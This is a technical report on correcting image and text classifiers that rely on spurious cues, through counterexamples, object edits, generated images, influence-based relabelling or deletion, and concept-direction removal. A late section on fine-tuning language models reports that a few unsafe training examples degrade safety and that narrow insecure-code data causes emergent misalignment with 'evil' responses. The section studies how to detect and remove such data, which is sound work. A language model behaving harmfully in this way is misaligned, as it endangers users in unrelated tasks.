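Taking the new value from the same class can preserve the association that the person wanted to break. In the digits with decoy squares, for example, every training image of a 3 has a square of the same shade, so a copy that takes its square from another 3 would keep the same cue.

Teso and Kersting use a max-margin linear classifier to explain the effect of counterexamples. This classifier must give every training example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label. In the earlier linear model with a true feature $x_1 = y$ and a cue $x_2 = 3y$, the original examples require $w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 1$. A counterexample with the cue reversed adds the requirement $w_1 - 3w_2 \ge 1$. Together they imply $w_1 \ge 1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so the classifier ignores the cue without anyone having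 to choose a penalty weight.

A neural network that minimises its average loss faces no such strict requirement, so the number of counterexamples matters. Teso and Kersting trained a small network on clothing images with decoy squares, and it reached 48% accuracy on the shifted test. Adding one copy of each training image with a randomised square raised this to 82%. With more copies per image, accuracy passed the 85% achieved with the input-gradient penalty. The feedback was simulated and marked every square correctly.

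The effect of counterexamples also depends on the type of model. Teso and Kersting used the small colour images in which the corner rule and the top-row rule each separate the classes, and gave corrections favouring one rule at a time. Counterexamples had little effect on a linear classifier with a penalty on squared weights, which tends to spread weight over many features. They clearly moved a classifier with a penalty on absolute weights, which sets most weights to zero, towards the favoured rule.

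### How many counterexamples are enough?

Suppose a training set has 100 images, half of them 3s and half 7s. In 95 of them, the 3s have a bright square and the 7s have a dark one. A model that uses only the square's brightness classifies those 95 correctly. The table shows how often this model would be right after someone adds copies of images with their labels unchanged.

| Copies added | Square agrees with label | Square disagrees | Share agreeing |
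|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 90 with the square reversed | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 100 with a random square | 145 | 55 | 72.5% |
| 500 with a random square | 345 | 255 | 57.5% |

Adding 90 reversed copies makes the square uninformative, provided each digit ends up with equal numbers of bright and dark squares. Deleting 90 of the 95 conforming images would also balance the data, but would leave only ten images to learn from.

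Random squares are less efficient because half of them agree with the label by chance. After $n$ random copies, the share of images in which the square agrees with the label is

$$\frac{95 + n/2}{100+n} = \frac12 + \frac{45}{100+n}.$$

It approaches 50% but never reaches it, and takes 4,400 copies to fall to 51%. A model may stop relying on the square after far fewer copies, because only the strokes still predict the label every time. This probably explains why a single random copy of each clothing image helped so much.

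### Keeping only the relevant region

If the feedback mask marks the right evidence, the system can keep the marked region and replace everything else with uniform grey. The reduced image keeps its label, and the model trains on both the full and reduced images. The model can fit the labels of the reduced images only by using the marked region, so nobody has to know what the spurious cue is, as long as it lies outside the mask.

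However, the full images still contain the cue with its usual label. A network could fit both sets of images perfectly by using the background when there is one and the object when the surroundings are grey. A counterexample with a reversed cue rules this out, because a network that followed the cue would get the label wrong. Filling the surroundings with backgrounds from the other class combines the two ideas and makes the edited images harder to tell apart from the full ones.

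The mask can leak information. If annotators draw larger boxes around malignant lesions than around benign ones, the size of the visible region predicts the diagnosis. A cue on the object, such as a person's clothing, remains in every reduced image.

Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, tested a version of CAIPI that leaves the relevant region alone and alters the rest. They collected 1,830 photographs from MS COCO, each showing one person, and trained networks to label the person as male or female. In each round they picked five images on which the network was either uncertain or both correct and more than 90% confident. They made one, three or five copies of each and altered the area outside the person's outline, for example by inverting the colours or reducing the number of tones.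 The outlines came from the dataset, so no person gave feedback.

They compared this method with an explanation penalty and with a combination of the two. The table shows selected results for one type of network, with Grad-CAM as the explainer.

| Training | Attribution on the background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74% | 74.6% |
| Counterexamples, uncertain images, one copy | 70% | 75.4% |
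| Counterexamples, uncertain images, five copies | 82% | 71.2% |
| Counterexamples, confident images, five copies | 58% | 66.1% |
| Penalty, confident images | 67% | 71.1% |
| Both, confident images, one copy | 51% | 73.3% |

Satriani and colleagues conclude that counterexamples shift the network's focus much more than the penalty does, but on this measure that is true only for confident images with five copies each. The counterexamples that moved the most attribution to the person also lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. Counterexamples alone raised accuracy only once, by 0.8 points, or about two of the 257 test images. The combined method offers the best compromise in the table.

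There was no shifted test, so the lower accuracy is hard to interpret. The network may have stopped using backgrounds that also help on the test images, or the altered copies may have harmed its training. The edits may also have left much of the cue in place, since a kitchen with inverted colours still has the outlines of a kitchen and the copies still pair it with its usual label. Clothing was inside the person's outline, so the copies reinforced any association between clothes and gender. Satriani and colleagues expect clothing-based bias with such outlines, but count it among the stereotypes they want to address.

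They also report that errors became more evenly divided between men and women. Women made up 53.8% of the misclassified people before correction and 52.0% after training with five copies of confident images. But total errors rose by a third, with misclassified men increasing from 11.7% to 16.3% of all test images and misclassified women from 13.7% to 17.6%.

### Adding and removing objects

A network can learn the grey boxes and altered backgrounds left by image edits as new cues. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) presents SPIRE, a method whose edits are designed to avoid this. SPIRE is meant for classifiers that use one object to detect another. For example, a network trained on MS COCO recognised 86.6% of tennis rackets in images with people, but only 41.2% in images without them.

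SPIRE's explanation is a single number for each pair of objects. For example, SPIRE removes the people from images that contain both a person and a racket, and measures how often the network's answer about the racket changes, which was 63% of the time for this network. In one image, a heat map could have led a viewer to conclude that the network was not using the person, yet the network failed to detect the racket once the person was removed.

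To correct the network, SPIRE adds edited images until a person is equally common in images with and without a racket. It removes an object by covering it with a grey box, and adds one by pasting it in from another image. The table shows the paper's example of 200 images, in which 90% of those with a person also have a racket.

| Image contains | Original | Edited images added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
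| Racket and person | 90 | None | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 40 with the person covered, 40 with a racket pasted in | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 40 with the racket covered, 40 with a person pasted in | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | None | 90 |

With SPIRE, 40 of the 80 images with a grey box contain a racket, and so do 40 of the 80 with a pasted object, so neither artifact predicts the label. A simpler approach, covering the person in all 90 images that show both objects, would put every grey box beside a racket, and the network could learn that a grey box means "racket".

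This balance isn't always possible. Some objects make the model less confident that another object is present, as cats do for ties. If the two objects rarely occur together, the missing combinations are images with both and images with neither. SPIRE creates images with both by pasting in an object and images with neither by covering one, so every pasted object goes with one label and every grey box with the other. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but in their controlled tests SPIRE was the most accurate method for strong correlations in either direction, while most earlier methods failed to help with negative correlations.

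SPIRE was also applied to three larger tasks. Average precision summarises the share of a classifier's detections that are correct as it finds more of the true cases. The balanced figures give equal weight to images with and without the spurious object.

| Task | Original data, before and after | Balanced data, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in MS COCO | 64.1 → 63.7 | 46.2 → 47.3 |
| Runway or street | 95.0 → 92.8 | 48.9 → 83.2 |
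| Skin lesions with stickers | 78.3 → 78.8 | 71.0 → 76.4 |

On MS COCO, SPIRE examined about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which removing one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Correcting all 29 at once improved balanced precision by only 1.1 points, but it reduced the gap in detection rates between images with and without the spurious object by 14%, and the gap in false alarms by 28%. Without further training, the network's score also rose from 38.9 to 41.3 on UnRel, a collection of objects in unusual settings. On a second collection it rose from 20.3 to 20.7, which is less than the variation between runs.

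The runway task shows that an artifact doesn't necessarily ruin a correction. The network used airplanes to recognise runways, but pasting objects can't turn a street into a runway. Plumb and colleagues therefore covered the airplanes with grey boxes in every image that had them and pasted airplanes into all the others. Grey boxes then predicted "runway" just as airplanes had, but this task still showed by far the largest gain. Thousands of images of streets with airplanes had broken the link between airplanes and runways. The test images were unedited photographs, so a learned association between grey boxes and runways would rarely have affected the results.

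The skin-lesion result is weaker evidence. There were too few malignant images with stickers to test on, so Plumb and colleagues created some by editing. A network trained on similar edits may classify such images more accurately than real ones. SPIRE also needs an outline of each object or some substitute for one, and cannot change properties such as colour.

### Asking a teacher to judge generated images

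Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, let an image generator choose the edit. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no mask and no advance knowledge of the cue. One round has four steps:

1. For each training image, a generator changes as little as possible until the classifier switches to another class.
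2. A teacher compares the two images and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it has not, the new image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

Suppose the classifier uses gender to recognise blond hair. The generator, asked for the smallest change that makes the classifier label a blond woman "not blond", may produce a blond man. The teacher still labels this image "blond", so it is added to the training set with that label. It works like a reversed copy in the count above, because the cue changes while the label stays the same. If the generator had darkened the hair instead, the change would have been legitimate. In the paper's main description, such images are added with the new label, but in its algorithm listing they are left out.

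Bender and colleagues also use the teacher's decisions to help choose the final model, since accuracy on ordinary validation images is a poor guide. They generate counterfactuals for the validation images and select the model with the largest share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts.

They tested the method on five datasets. In the first four, the cue was strongly correlated with the label and there were 1,000 training images. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue. The "random edits" come from the same underlying image generator but are not targeted at the classifier's weaknesses.

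| Task and cue | No correction | Random edits | Best other method | Counterfactual teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background brightness | 51.1 | 54.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, copyright tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital | 55.3 | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Ovarian follicle type, follicle size | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

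In the follicle task, growing follicles differ from primordial ones in the layers of cells around the egg cell, but they are also usually larger. Size alone gives the right answer in 1,235 of the 1,507 images. Covering or randomising pixels can't remove the size cue without also removing the follicle. A generator can instead produce an image of a large primordial follicle, and the teacher can keep its original label.

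The method also works when the cue agrees with the label in every training image, because the generator creates exceptions. Methods that give more weight to existing exceptions would have none to use in that case.

These results depend heavily on the teacher. In most experiments the teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. Anyone who had such a network could use it instead of the corrected classifier. Bender and colleagues argue that their method was at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect information about which images contained the cue. A teacher that has already learned the right rule is arguably a greater advantage than that information. The table therefore shows what the method can do with near-perfect feedback.

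Bender and colleagues compared different teachers only on the simplest task, the square, with a weaker correlation and a single round of correction. One teacher was a person who accepted or rejected pairs of images, and another used a mask to check whether most of the change lay in the relevant region. Both improved the classifier, though less than the oracle did. A teacher that decided at random reduced accuracy to chance. The judgements matter here, unlike the human scores in HINT and SCR, where meaningless feedback worked just as well. But random decisions remove the teacher's information and also add images whose real evidence has changed while their labels have stayed the same. The random edits in the table are therefore a fairer test of what extra generated images achieve without a teacher, and they helped on only two of the five tasks.

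The results depend as much on the generator as on the teacher. Bender and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with three other generators. On the tumour images, none of these raised accuracy above the uncorrected 55.3%, and two lowered it. On the square task, two made no difference and the third raised accuracy to 88.1%. According to Bender and colleagues, such generators may favour changes that affect few pixels, fail to find a change that switches the classifier's answer, or produce too little variety. For instance, a generator that always alters the copyright tag would never reveal that a classifier relies on the background.

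### Generating the other view of an X-ray

Some cues affect the whole image. In most chest X-rays, the beam passes either from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, often with the patient lying down. The view changes how the entire chest looks, so no mask can separate its effects from the evidence of disease.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents RadCF, a generator that can change the view of an X-ray. RadCF converts the X-ray into a code that resembles random noise, using the recorded view, age, sex and presence of effusion (fluid around the lungs). It then generates an image from the same code with a different view and everything else unchanged. No teacher is needed because the requested change is known in advance.

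To test whether such images can correct a classifier, Xing and colleagues selected training data in which the view predicted effusion. At the strongest setting, 81% of back-to-front images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of front-to-back images. They then doubled the training set in three ways: by duplicating images from the rare combinations of view and diagnosis, by adding ordinary variations such as crops and rotations, or by adding generated images with the view changed. The enlarged sets were the same size, so differences in their results can't come from the amount of data.

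The table shows results for the strongest setting. The second column gives the share of test images whose classification changed when RadCF changed the view. The other columns show the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

| Added to the training set | Answers that changed | AUC, generated images | AUC, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.3% | 0.531 | 0.703 |
| Duplicates of rare combinations | 46.8% | 0.581 | 0.734 |
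| Ordinary variations | 65.5% | 0.528 | 0.714 |
| Images with the view changed | 11.5% | 0.683 | 0.712 |

Only the generated images made the classifier's predictions largely independent of the view. Duplicating images understandably had a weak effect, because there were only 31 front-to-back images with effusion to duplicate, and a network can memorise so few without learning what effusion looks like in that view.

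On real X-rays, however, the generated images gave no advantage. The four AUC values differ by about as much as results vary between training runs, and duplicates have the highest average. The evidence for the correction therefore comes from generated test images. Because a classifier might learn to fit one generator's edits, Xing and colleagues used a separately trained version of RadCF for the test. But both versions share a design and learned from the same collection of X-rays, so they could still leave similar artifacts.

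The generated images may also have the wrong labels. In the main evaluation of RadCF, a separate classifier's output matched the original effusion status in only 73% of images after the edit changed the view. Some of the other 27% are probably classifier errors, since the classifier is imperfect on real X-rays too. In the rest, the edit may have added or removed signs of fluid, and those images would enter the training set with the wrong label. Pairs of real X-rays showing the same patient in both views at about the same time would allow a check without a generator.

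## Can errors be traced to training examples and fixed by removing or relabelling them?

Counterexamples, pasted objects and generated images add to the training data, but some errors come from examples already in it. Teso, Stammer and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because of a mislabelled training image. A heat map of the husky would show which pixels the classifier used, but those might well be the right ones. Training-data attribution traces the mistake to the mislabelled image, which an annotator can then delete or relabel.

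The direct way to measure how much one training example contributed to an error is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. Checking 50,000 examples this way takes 50,000 training runs. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the result without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning and used them to debug models and find errors in datasets.

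### Estimating the effect of leaving out one example

Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the total loss. The estimate uses two quantities computed at that point. The gradient $g_i$ is the list of slopes of example $i$'s loss with respect to each parameter, not each input. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and it measures how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. Without example $i$, the parameters would be approximately

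$$\hat\theta_{-i} \approx \hat\theta + H^{-1}g_i .$$

The dot product of the shift $H^{-1}g_i$ and the gradient of the loss on a misclassified input estimates how deleting example $i$ would affect that error. If the product is negative, deleting the example should reduce the error.

In an example invented for this report, a model consists of a single number $\theta$, fitted to the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, where the 10 is a typing error. With a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ for each value $x$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 2.8. The gradient for the 10 is 2.8 − 10 = −7.2. Each value contributes 1 to the second derivative of the total loss, so $H$ is 5. The estimated shift in $\theta$ from removing the 10 is −7.2/5 = −1.44, which gives 1.36. Refitting without the 10 gives 1.0.

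The estimated shift is too small because it uses the curvature of all five losses, although only four remain. Dividing by 4 instead gives the exact shift, −1.8. In this model, the estimate for removing $k$ of $n$ values is $1-k/n$ times the true shift, which is 80% here but 99.9% for one value in a thousand. The estimate becomes unreliable when the deleted examples supply much of the curvature. This can happen if an example is unusual, if the model has many parameters relative to the amount of data, or if someone deletes a large group at once.

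Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for the missing curvature by dividing each example's estimate by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage, roughly its share of the curvature. In the example of the mean, the 10 has a leverage of 1/5, so the corrected shift is −1.44/0.8 = −1.8. They tested this on five datasets of images, text and sound, deleting between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitting the classifier. The ordinary estimate was typically too small, while the corrected one stayed close to the true effect. The two estimates agreed when examples greatly outnumbered parameters or when the weight penalty was strong.

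An estimate that is too small can still rank examples correctly. In the mean, all five values have the same leverage, so the 10 still ranks as the most influential. But when leverage varies, the estimate understates influence most for the most unusual examples, which may be the ones that need checking.

The estimates are also less accurate for large groups of examples. If the data contain a second mistyped 10, the mean of the six values is 4. Removing both 10s shifts the mean by −3, but their estimates add up to −2. The corrected estimates add up to only −2.4 because each correction allows for the loss of just one value. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term for groups. In linear models, this brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining.

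### What changes in a deep network

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Deep networks often meet neither condition, since training may stop early and their loss surfaces are irregular. Koh and Liang report that the approximations can still provide useful information about such networks. But Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, found that the standard calculation gave unstable rankings of examples, and that wrong labels made this worse by distorting the curvature.

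Rubinstein and Hopkins's results are not conclusive, because they trained only a logistic regression on features from a fixed network. Checking the estimates on a whole network is also difficult, because random choices in training make two networks differ even when they are trained on the same data, and this can hide the effect of removing one example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) therefore warns that a method whose estimates agree with retraining may still miss the relevant examples.

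### Questioning both sides of a disagreement

Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues use influence to find wrong labels. Their method, CINCER, is for a classifier that receives labelled examples one at a time, with an annotator available to check some of them. For each example, CINCER subtracts the probability the classifier gives the supplied label from the probability it gives its own prediction. If the classifier gives "7" a probability of 0.7 and the supplied label "1" a probability of 0.1, the difference is 0.6. In the experiments, a difference of 0.2 or more counted as suspicious.

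The suspicion may come from a wrong label that the classifier learned from earlier. CINCER therefore searches the training set for the example that most supports the classifier's answer, which here is the image labelled "7" whose removal would most raise the probability of "1". The paper's term for it is "counter-example", but it differs from the counterexamples that CAIPI creates. The annotator sees both images and can relabel either or both.

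To make the search stable, Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. This matrix is an average of products of gradients, so it never indicates negative curvature. They compute it only for the network's last layer.

Experiments compared CINCER with alternative methods on five datasets, including census records, newsgroup posts and handwritten digits, with 20% of the training labels corrupted at random. One alternative asked the annotator only about the new example. Another deleted the supporting example whenever the annotator confirmed the new example's label. CINCER corrected between 33% and 80% more labels than the alternatives and achieved higher F1 scores. It found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the other methods, and only about 5% of its questions involved no wrong label.

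Relabelling thus worked better than deletion, which discards a usable input along with its wrong label. Choosing examples by influence also seems to have helped, beyond the benefit of rechecking old data. When the researchers chose the most similar training example instead of the most influential one, F1 scores were lower, even on the census records, where both methods corrected the same number of labels.

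The comparison omits a simpler method, which is to recheck the old examples with the highest loss, meaning those to whose labels the current classifier assigns the lowest probability. The alternative that checks only new examples is similar, but it doesn't recheck old ones.

The errors in these experiments were random, and the corrections presumably came from the original labels, so the annotator was always right. Systematic errors should be harder to find. If an annotator labels every husky as a wolf, the classifier learns to predict "wolf" for huskies, and the next wrong label doesn't look suspicious. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues leave this kind of noise to future work. *InfFeed* (2024) uses influence in a similar way to choose which automatically assigned labels annotators should recheck.

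### Strengthening useful examples

Influence can also identify examples that should be given more weight. *HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) used it to correct the language model BERT on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models often predict that it does whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. "The judge behind the lawyer smiled" contains the words "the lawyer smiled", but it doesn't imply that the lawyer smiled. A heat map over single words shows this fault poorly because the fault lies in the relation between the sentences.

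HILDIF starts from five validation examples. For each one, it retrieves the 10 or 20 training examples that would most reduce the model's loss if they had more weight. A person then rates from 1 to 5 how similar each training example is to the validation example (similar examples contain the same misleading pattern). HILDIF makes ten paraphrases of a training example for each point of its rating, so an example rated 3 yields 30 paraphrases. It then trains the model further on these paraphrases.

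The test set, HANS, covers three patterns: the second sentence reuses words from the first, repeats a continuous stretch of it, or repeats a complete grammatical unit from it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the second sentence does not follow from the first, using 20 training examples for each validation example. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training | Reused words | Continuous stretch | Grammatical unit |
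|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| Random validation examples, with ratings | 2.1 | 4.2 | 19.2 |
| Chosen validation examples, no ratings | 3.8 | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| Chosen validation examples, with ratings | 20.8 | 18.8 | 41.6 |

The ratings helped a lot when the researchers chose validation examples that contained a known pattern. Extra data can't explain this gain, because without ratings every training example received the maximum of 50 paraphrases. The ratings hardly helped when the validation examples were chosen at random, and Zylberajch and colleagues suggest this is because most of those pairs were hard to compare.

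Accuracy on these sentences remained below chance in all the results, and it fell when the second sentence did follow from the first, from 99.6% to 92.7% for reused words. Averaged over both kinds of sentence, accuracy on the three patterns rose from 50–52% to 57–66%. One expert, who knew which fault to look for, supplied all the ratings, so the experiment shows a partial repair of a known fault.

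### Deleting the examples that harm a group

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) uses attribution to decide which training examples to delete, and measures success by worst-group accuracy. In one task, a classifier labels faces as young or old, and the training data contain too many young women and old men. A classifier that relies on gender does badly on old women and young men.

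Their method, D3M, approximates the network's performance on an example $z$ as a sum over the training examples in a set $D$:

$$f(z;\theta(D)) \approx \sum_{i\in D}\tau(z)_i .$$

Here $f$ is the log-odds of the correct class, and $\tau(z)_i$ is the contribution of training example $i$. If the contribution is negative, the network should do better on $z$ without that example. D3M averages the contributions over each group in a small validation set, gives more weight to groups with higher loss, and deletes every training example whose weighted average is negative. Only the validation images need group labels. To estimate the contributions, Jain and colleagues typically train 100 networks, each on half the data.

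The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The method in the equal-groups row deletes examples at random and needs group labels for the whole training set.

| Training | Age | Blond hair | Bird type | Text inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| More weight on misclassified examples | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| Equal groups | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
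| D3M | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| D3M, groups inferred from attributions | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

On the age task, balancing the groups requires deleting 30,000 of 50,000 images, while D3M needed to delete only about 10,000. D3M's extra precision helps on this task and on text inference, but on the other two tasks it is less than 2 points better than random deletion.

The method in the last row replaces human group labels by splitting examples along the main direction in which attributions vary across the validation set. This wasn't fully automatic on the text task, where the researchers inspected the candidate directions and picked the one that captured negation words.

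Jain and colleagues found that D3M gave particularly negative scores to images of young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows, and that many images in the worst-scoring categories contained labelling errors. Their example is platinum-blond hair marked as grey, but the age classifier was not trained on hair-colour labels, so it is unclear how often wrong age labels caused the negative scores. Deleting all images in the five worst-scoring categories raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, compared with 75.6% for D3M.

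### When deletion can't help

Deletion works only if the data contain enough examples that contradict the spurious cue. In the blond-hair task, 94% of the images labelled "blond" show women, so leaving equal numbers of men and women would mean deleting 88 of every 100 such images. That would still leave enough images in a large collection, but not in a small set of medical images.

If the cue is present in every example of a class, deleting examples doesn't stop the model from relying on it. In the earlier linear model with a true feature $x_1=y$ and a cue $x_2=3y$, fitting any training example requires $w_1+3w_2=1$, so deleting all but one leaves the weights at 0.1 and 0.3. Relabelling can't help either, because the labels are already right. Fixing the model requires adding examples in which the cue and the label disagree, or constraining the model directly.

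Spurious cues also make it risky to delete the examples with the highest loss. In the earlier set of 100 digit images, a model that follows the corner square has the highest loss on the five exceptions, so this rule would delete the only images that contradict the cue. The method in the second row of the table above instead gives misclassified examples more weight, and it raised worst-group accuracy on all four tasks. High loss is a reasonable sign of a wrong label when errors are random, but not when the model relies on a spurious cue. An annotator can tell which is the case by looking at the example.

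### Filtering the data for fine-tuning a language model

Developers often adapt a trained language model by training it further on a smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning. A few harmful examples in that dataset can make the model less safe. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution can find them. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and gave each attribution method a separate set of unsafe examples for reference. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe responses to unsafe requests, such as refusals.

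The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one. LESS is an attribution method that compares gradients. Representation similarity, a simpler baseline, compares the model's internal representations of the texts. WildGuard is a ready-made safety classifier.

| Model and method | Harmless conversations | Safe responses added |
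|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Pythia 1B, similarity | 0.672 | 0.498 |
| Pythia 1B, LESS | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |

The simpler method beats LESS on both Llama models. Both methods do much worse in the harder version, where they wrongly flag many refusals as unsafe because the texts are similar. Deleting those refusals could remove the data that teach the model to refuse. Jiao and colleagues report that retraining without the 30 examples LESS ranked highest did make the model safer, but their main results don't include a test of deleting high-loss examples. A ready-made classifier seems the better choice for a familiar kind of harm, while attribution may be more useful for faults that no classifier covers.

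Attribution also helped little in choosing useful examples. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on selected data and tested it on knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Random selection scored 60.2%, 59.6% and 65.6% on average. The attribution method LESS scored 60.0%, 59.5% and 64.2% with 11 times the computation. A weighted form of representation similarity scored highest on knowledge (62.4%) and reasoning (66.9%).

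*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports a more favourable result. GPT-2, a small language model, reached a lower evaluation loss when fine-tuned on the 60% of examples with the highest attribution scores than when fine-tuned on a random subset. Scores computed before fine-tuning worked about as well as those computed afterwards. This suggests that the scores may largely reflect how closely the texts match the evaluation set, which a similarity measure might capture with less computation. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes the wider evidence as conflicting. BM25, a search method based on shared words, does better than gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and worse on others.

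Attribution has also traced emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, behaves badly in unrelated situations. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that attribution reliably found examples whose removal changed this behaviour. Filters that need less computation, based on a model's internal features, matched or beat influence functions when the fine-tuning data resembled the evaluation questions, but sometimes failed completely when it did not. Fine-tuning on all the insecure-code data gave an "evil" response score near 1%, while fine-tuning on only the highest-ranked examples gave scores about ten times as high. This shows that these examples can cause the behaviour, but not that the remaining data are harmless.

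Experiments that delete data also need a control model, trained after deleting the same number of random examples. *LoRIF* (2026) points out that, with a fixed number of passes through the data, a smaller dataset means fewer training steps. A change in behaviour after deletion may therefore come partly from shorter training. The control separates this effect from that of removing the chosen examples.

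## Can a trained model be corrected without training it again?

Deleting or relabelling training examples doesn't change a trained model until someone retrains it. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues developed to correct for spurious cues they had found in ImageNet, modifies the trained network directly. It represents a spurious cue as a concept direction in one of the network's internal layers. Augmentative ClArC adds the cue to examples of every class and trains the later layers for a few more rounds. Projective ClArC removes the cue's direction from the internal representation and needs no further training.

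### Estimating the direction of a cue

The estimate comes from the network's activations at a chosen layer for images with and without the cue, as with any concept direction. Each image needs only a yes-or-no label rather than a mask, so the method also suits cues that have no location, such as brightness.

Anders and colleagues fit a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between the two groups, and use the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, found that such directions often diverge from the cue's real effect. They prefer a direction based on correlation:

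$$v \propto \sum_x \big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(t(x)-\bar t\,\big),$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, $t(x)$ is 1 if the image contains the cue and 0 otherwise, and the bars denote averages.

The two can differ. In an example invented for this report, one neuron's activation is $t+n$ and another's is $n$, where $n$ is variation unrelated to the cue. The second neuron is a suppressor, like the watermark input in the earlier example about heat maps, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). But adding the cue to an image changes only the first neuron, so the cue's real direction is (1, 0), which the correlation formula also gives. Projecting out (1, −1) would leave half of the cue's effect in the first neuron and add an equal amount to the second, which the cue had not affected.

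Dreyer and colleagues measured the difference by adding cues to images and comparing the average change in activations with each estimated direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the network VGG-16, the correlation method scored above 0.9 and the classifiers scored below 0.6.

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) compared the correlation method with a linear classifier image by image. For a green box planted in drawings of birds, the correlation method scored 0.82 and the linear classifier 0.10. For light reflections added to skin-lesion photographs, the scores were 0.62 and 0.34. These estimates came from pairs of images that differed only in the cue. With ordinary images from the dataset, the correlation method's scores fell to 0.56 for the green box and 0.47 for the reflections.

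Gupta and Narayanan (2024) point out in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* that the direction also depends on the chosen examples. The ImageNet stole pictures that have rounded corners all show the same person in the same blue stole, so the direction estimated from them captured both the corners and the stole. When Anders and colleagues projected it out at a late layer, the heat maps lost relevance mainly on the stole and gained some on the corners. On Adience, a collection of face photographs, they estimated a direction for shirt collars from photographs of men only. In photographs of women, it responded to a pearl necklace and to the outline of long hair.

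How well a cue separates also depends on the layer. Simple cues in a fixed position, such as a border, separated best in early layers, while cues that vary in position and appearance, such as a mannequin's head, separated best in late ones.

### Adding the cue to every class

Augmentative ClArC works like training on counterexamples, except that it can add the cue inside the network, so nobody has to edit an image. The layers up to the chosen one stay fixed so that the direction keeps its meaning. For a random share of training images from all classes, the method sets the value along the cue's direction to its average in images that contain the cue. It then trains the later layers with the labels unchanged. If the cue looks the same in every image, as a watermark does, the method of Anders and colleagues can also paste it into the images.

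They tested this on the networks trained with 20% of one digit's images in colour. All of these networks were about 99% accurate on ordinary test images, but the worst one's accuracy fell to 10% when every test digit had the cue's colour. After further training with 20% of every digit's images in colour, all of them did nearly as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones.

The results on 100 ImageNet classes were mixed. To correct the network, the researchers pasted cues into the training images and trained it for ten more rounds. They then compared it with a network given the same extra training on unaltered images. When they added a jigsaw cutting pattern to every validation image, the comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network's recovered to about 50%. The correction also clearly helped with the Chinese characters found on pictures of cartons. But adding the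 garbage-truck watermark barely affected either network, which suggests the original network hardly relied on the watermark, although its heat maps had highlighted it.

Anders and colleagues repeated the experiment with cues added in an internal layer, and the corrected networks did far better than the comparison networks on all four cues. But the researchers added the cues using the same direction they had used in training. The result shows that the networks became insensitive to that direction, which may or may not represent the cue. For a coloured pattern on ocarinas, the heat maps indicated that the direction didn't represent the whole pattern.

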